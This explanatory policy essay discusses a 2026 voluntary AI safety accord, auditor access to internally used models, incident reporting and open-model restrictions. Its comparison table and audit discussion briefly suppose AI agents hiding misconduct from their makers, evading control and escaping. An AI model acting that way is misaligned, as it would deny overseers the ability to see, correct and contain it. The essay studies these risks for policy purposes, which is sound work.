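On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026), it also covers protection against unintended access to systems, and Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. The accord is not backed by law, but *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign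 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) says it leaves room for later legislation.

Because the terms are only "morally binding," nobody can sue a company for breaking them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums them up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

*Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that the administration's task force and the companies met on 3 December and set deadlines for four of the agreement's goals. The companies are to hire external auditors by 31 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives January dates for control standards and board reviews.

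The audits' usefulness will depend on what the auditors are allowed to see. A company can use a model internally for months before releasing it, and an auditor who examined only released products would miss anything the model did in that time. Apollo Research's *Global Policy* page lists a 2025 report that calls this "a critical blind spot". The gap matters for rogue-agent risk because an unreleased model is often the company's most capable one and may be working on the company's own software. It also matters for Farrell and colleagues' concerns, because a private lead in AI gives the company power that the public can't see.

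Apollo also proposed a national system for handling AI incidents. Narayanan and Kapoor want early warning systems, which would need much the same reports. The table compares the reasons each side could give for these measures and for two others on which they disagree.

| Policy | For someone who sees AI as a social or normal technology | For someone who fears rogue agents |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Companies shouldn't be the only judges of products that affect everyone. | An agent may hide misconduct that its makers would rather not find. |
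| Incident reporting | Reports show which harms are really occurring. | Reports may reveal agents evading control while the damage is still small. |
| Stronger defences for hospitals, power grids and other essential services | They limit what criminals can do with AI. | They limit what an escaped agent can do. |
| Limits on development | They are costly, hard to enforce and give governments too much power. | They may be the only protection that comes early enough. |
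| Restrictions on open models | They leave AI in the hands of a few companies. | Nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. |

### Open models and limits on development

Open models are the hardest case. Their developers publish the models' internal numbers, so anyone can run a copy, change it or remove its safeguards. If such a model proved dangerous, no company could switch off every copy. But Farrell and Shalizi expect that if small, cheap models can do much of the work of large ones, they will spread economic power more widely. Restricting open models would therefore strengthen the few companies whose dominance worries Farrell and colleagues.

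A government can favour one side without deciding to. In August 2026, the administration reportedly completed a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release but kept it private. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) found that companies working with open models didn't know whether they could submit them. Some argued that leaving open models out could hurt their makers more than including them, because customers might choose closed models that seemed to have government approval.

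People disagree about limits on development mainly because they disagree about whether mistakes can be undone. If mistakes can be undone, it is reasonable to let developers continue and respond to harms as they appear, but if the first serious mistake could be permanent, the limits have to come before it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain in one section why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, and there may be no middle ground on this point.

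A short delay before release comes closest to a compromise. Narayanan and Kapoor consider voluntary testing before release a fairly mild intervention that could give defenders time to prepare. According to Fortune, the unpublished framework includes a 30-day review during which even the company's own employees would have limited access to the model. The review would also restrict internal use that auditors might otherwise miss, but only for a month.
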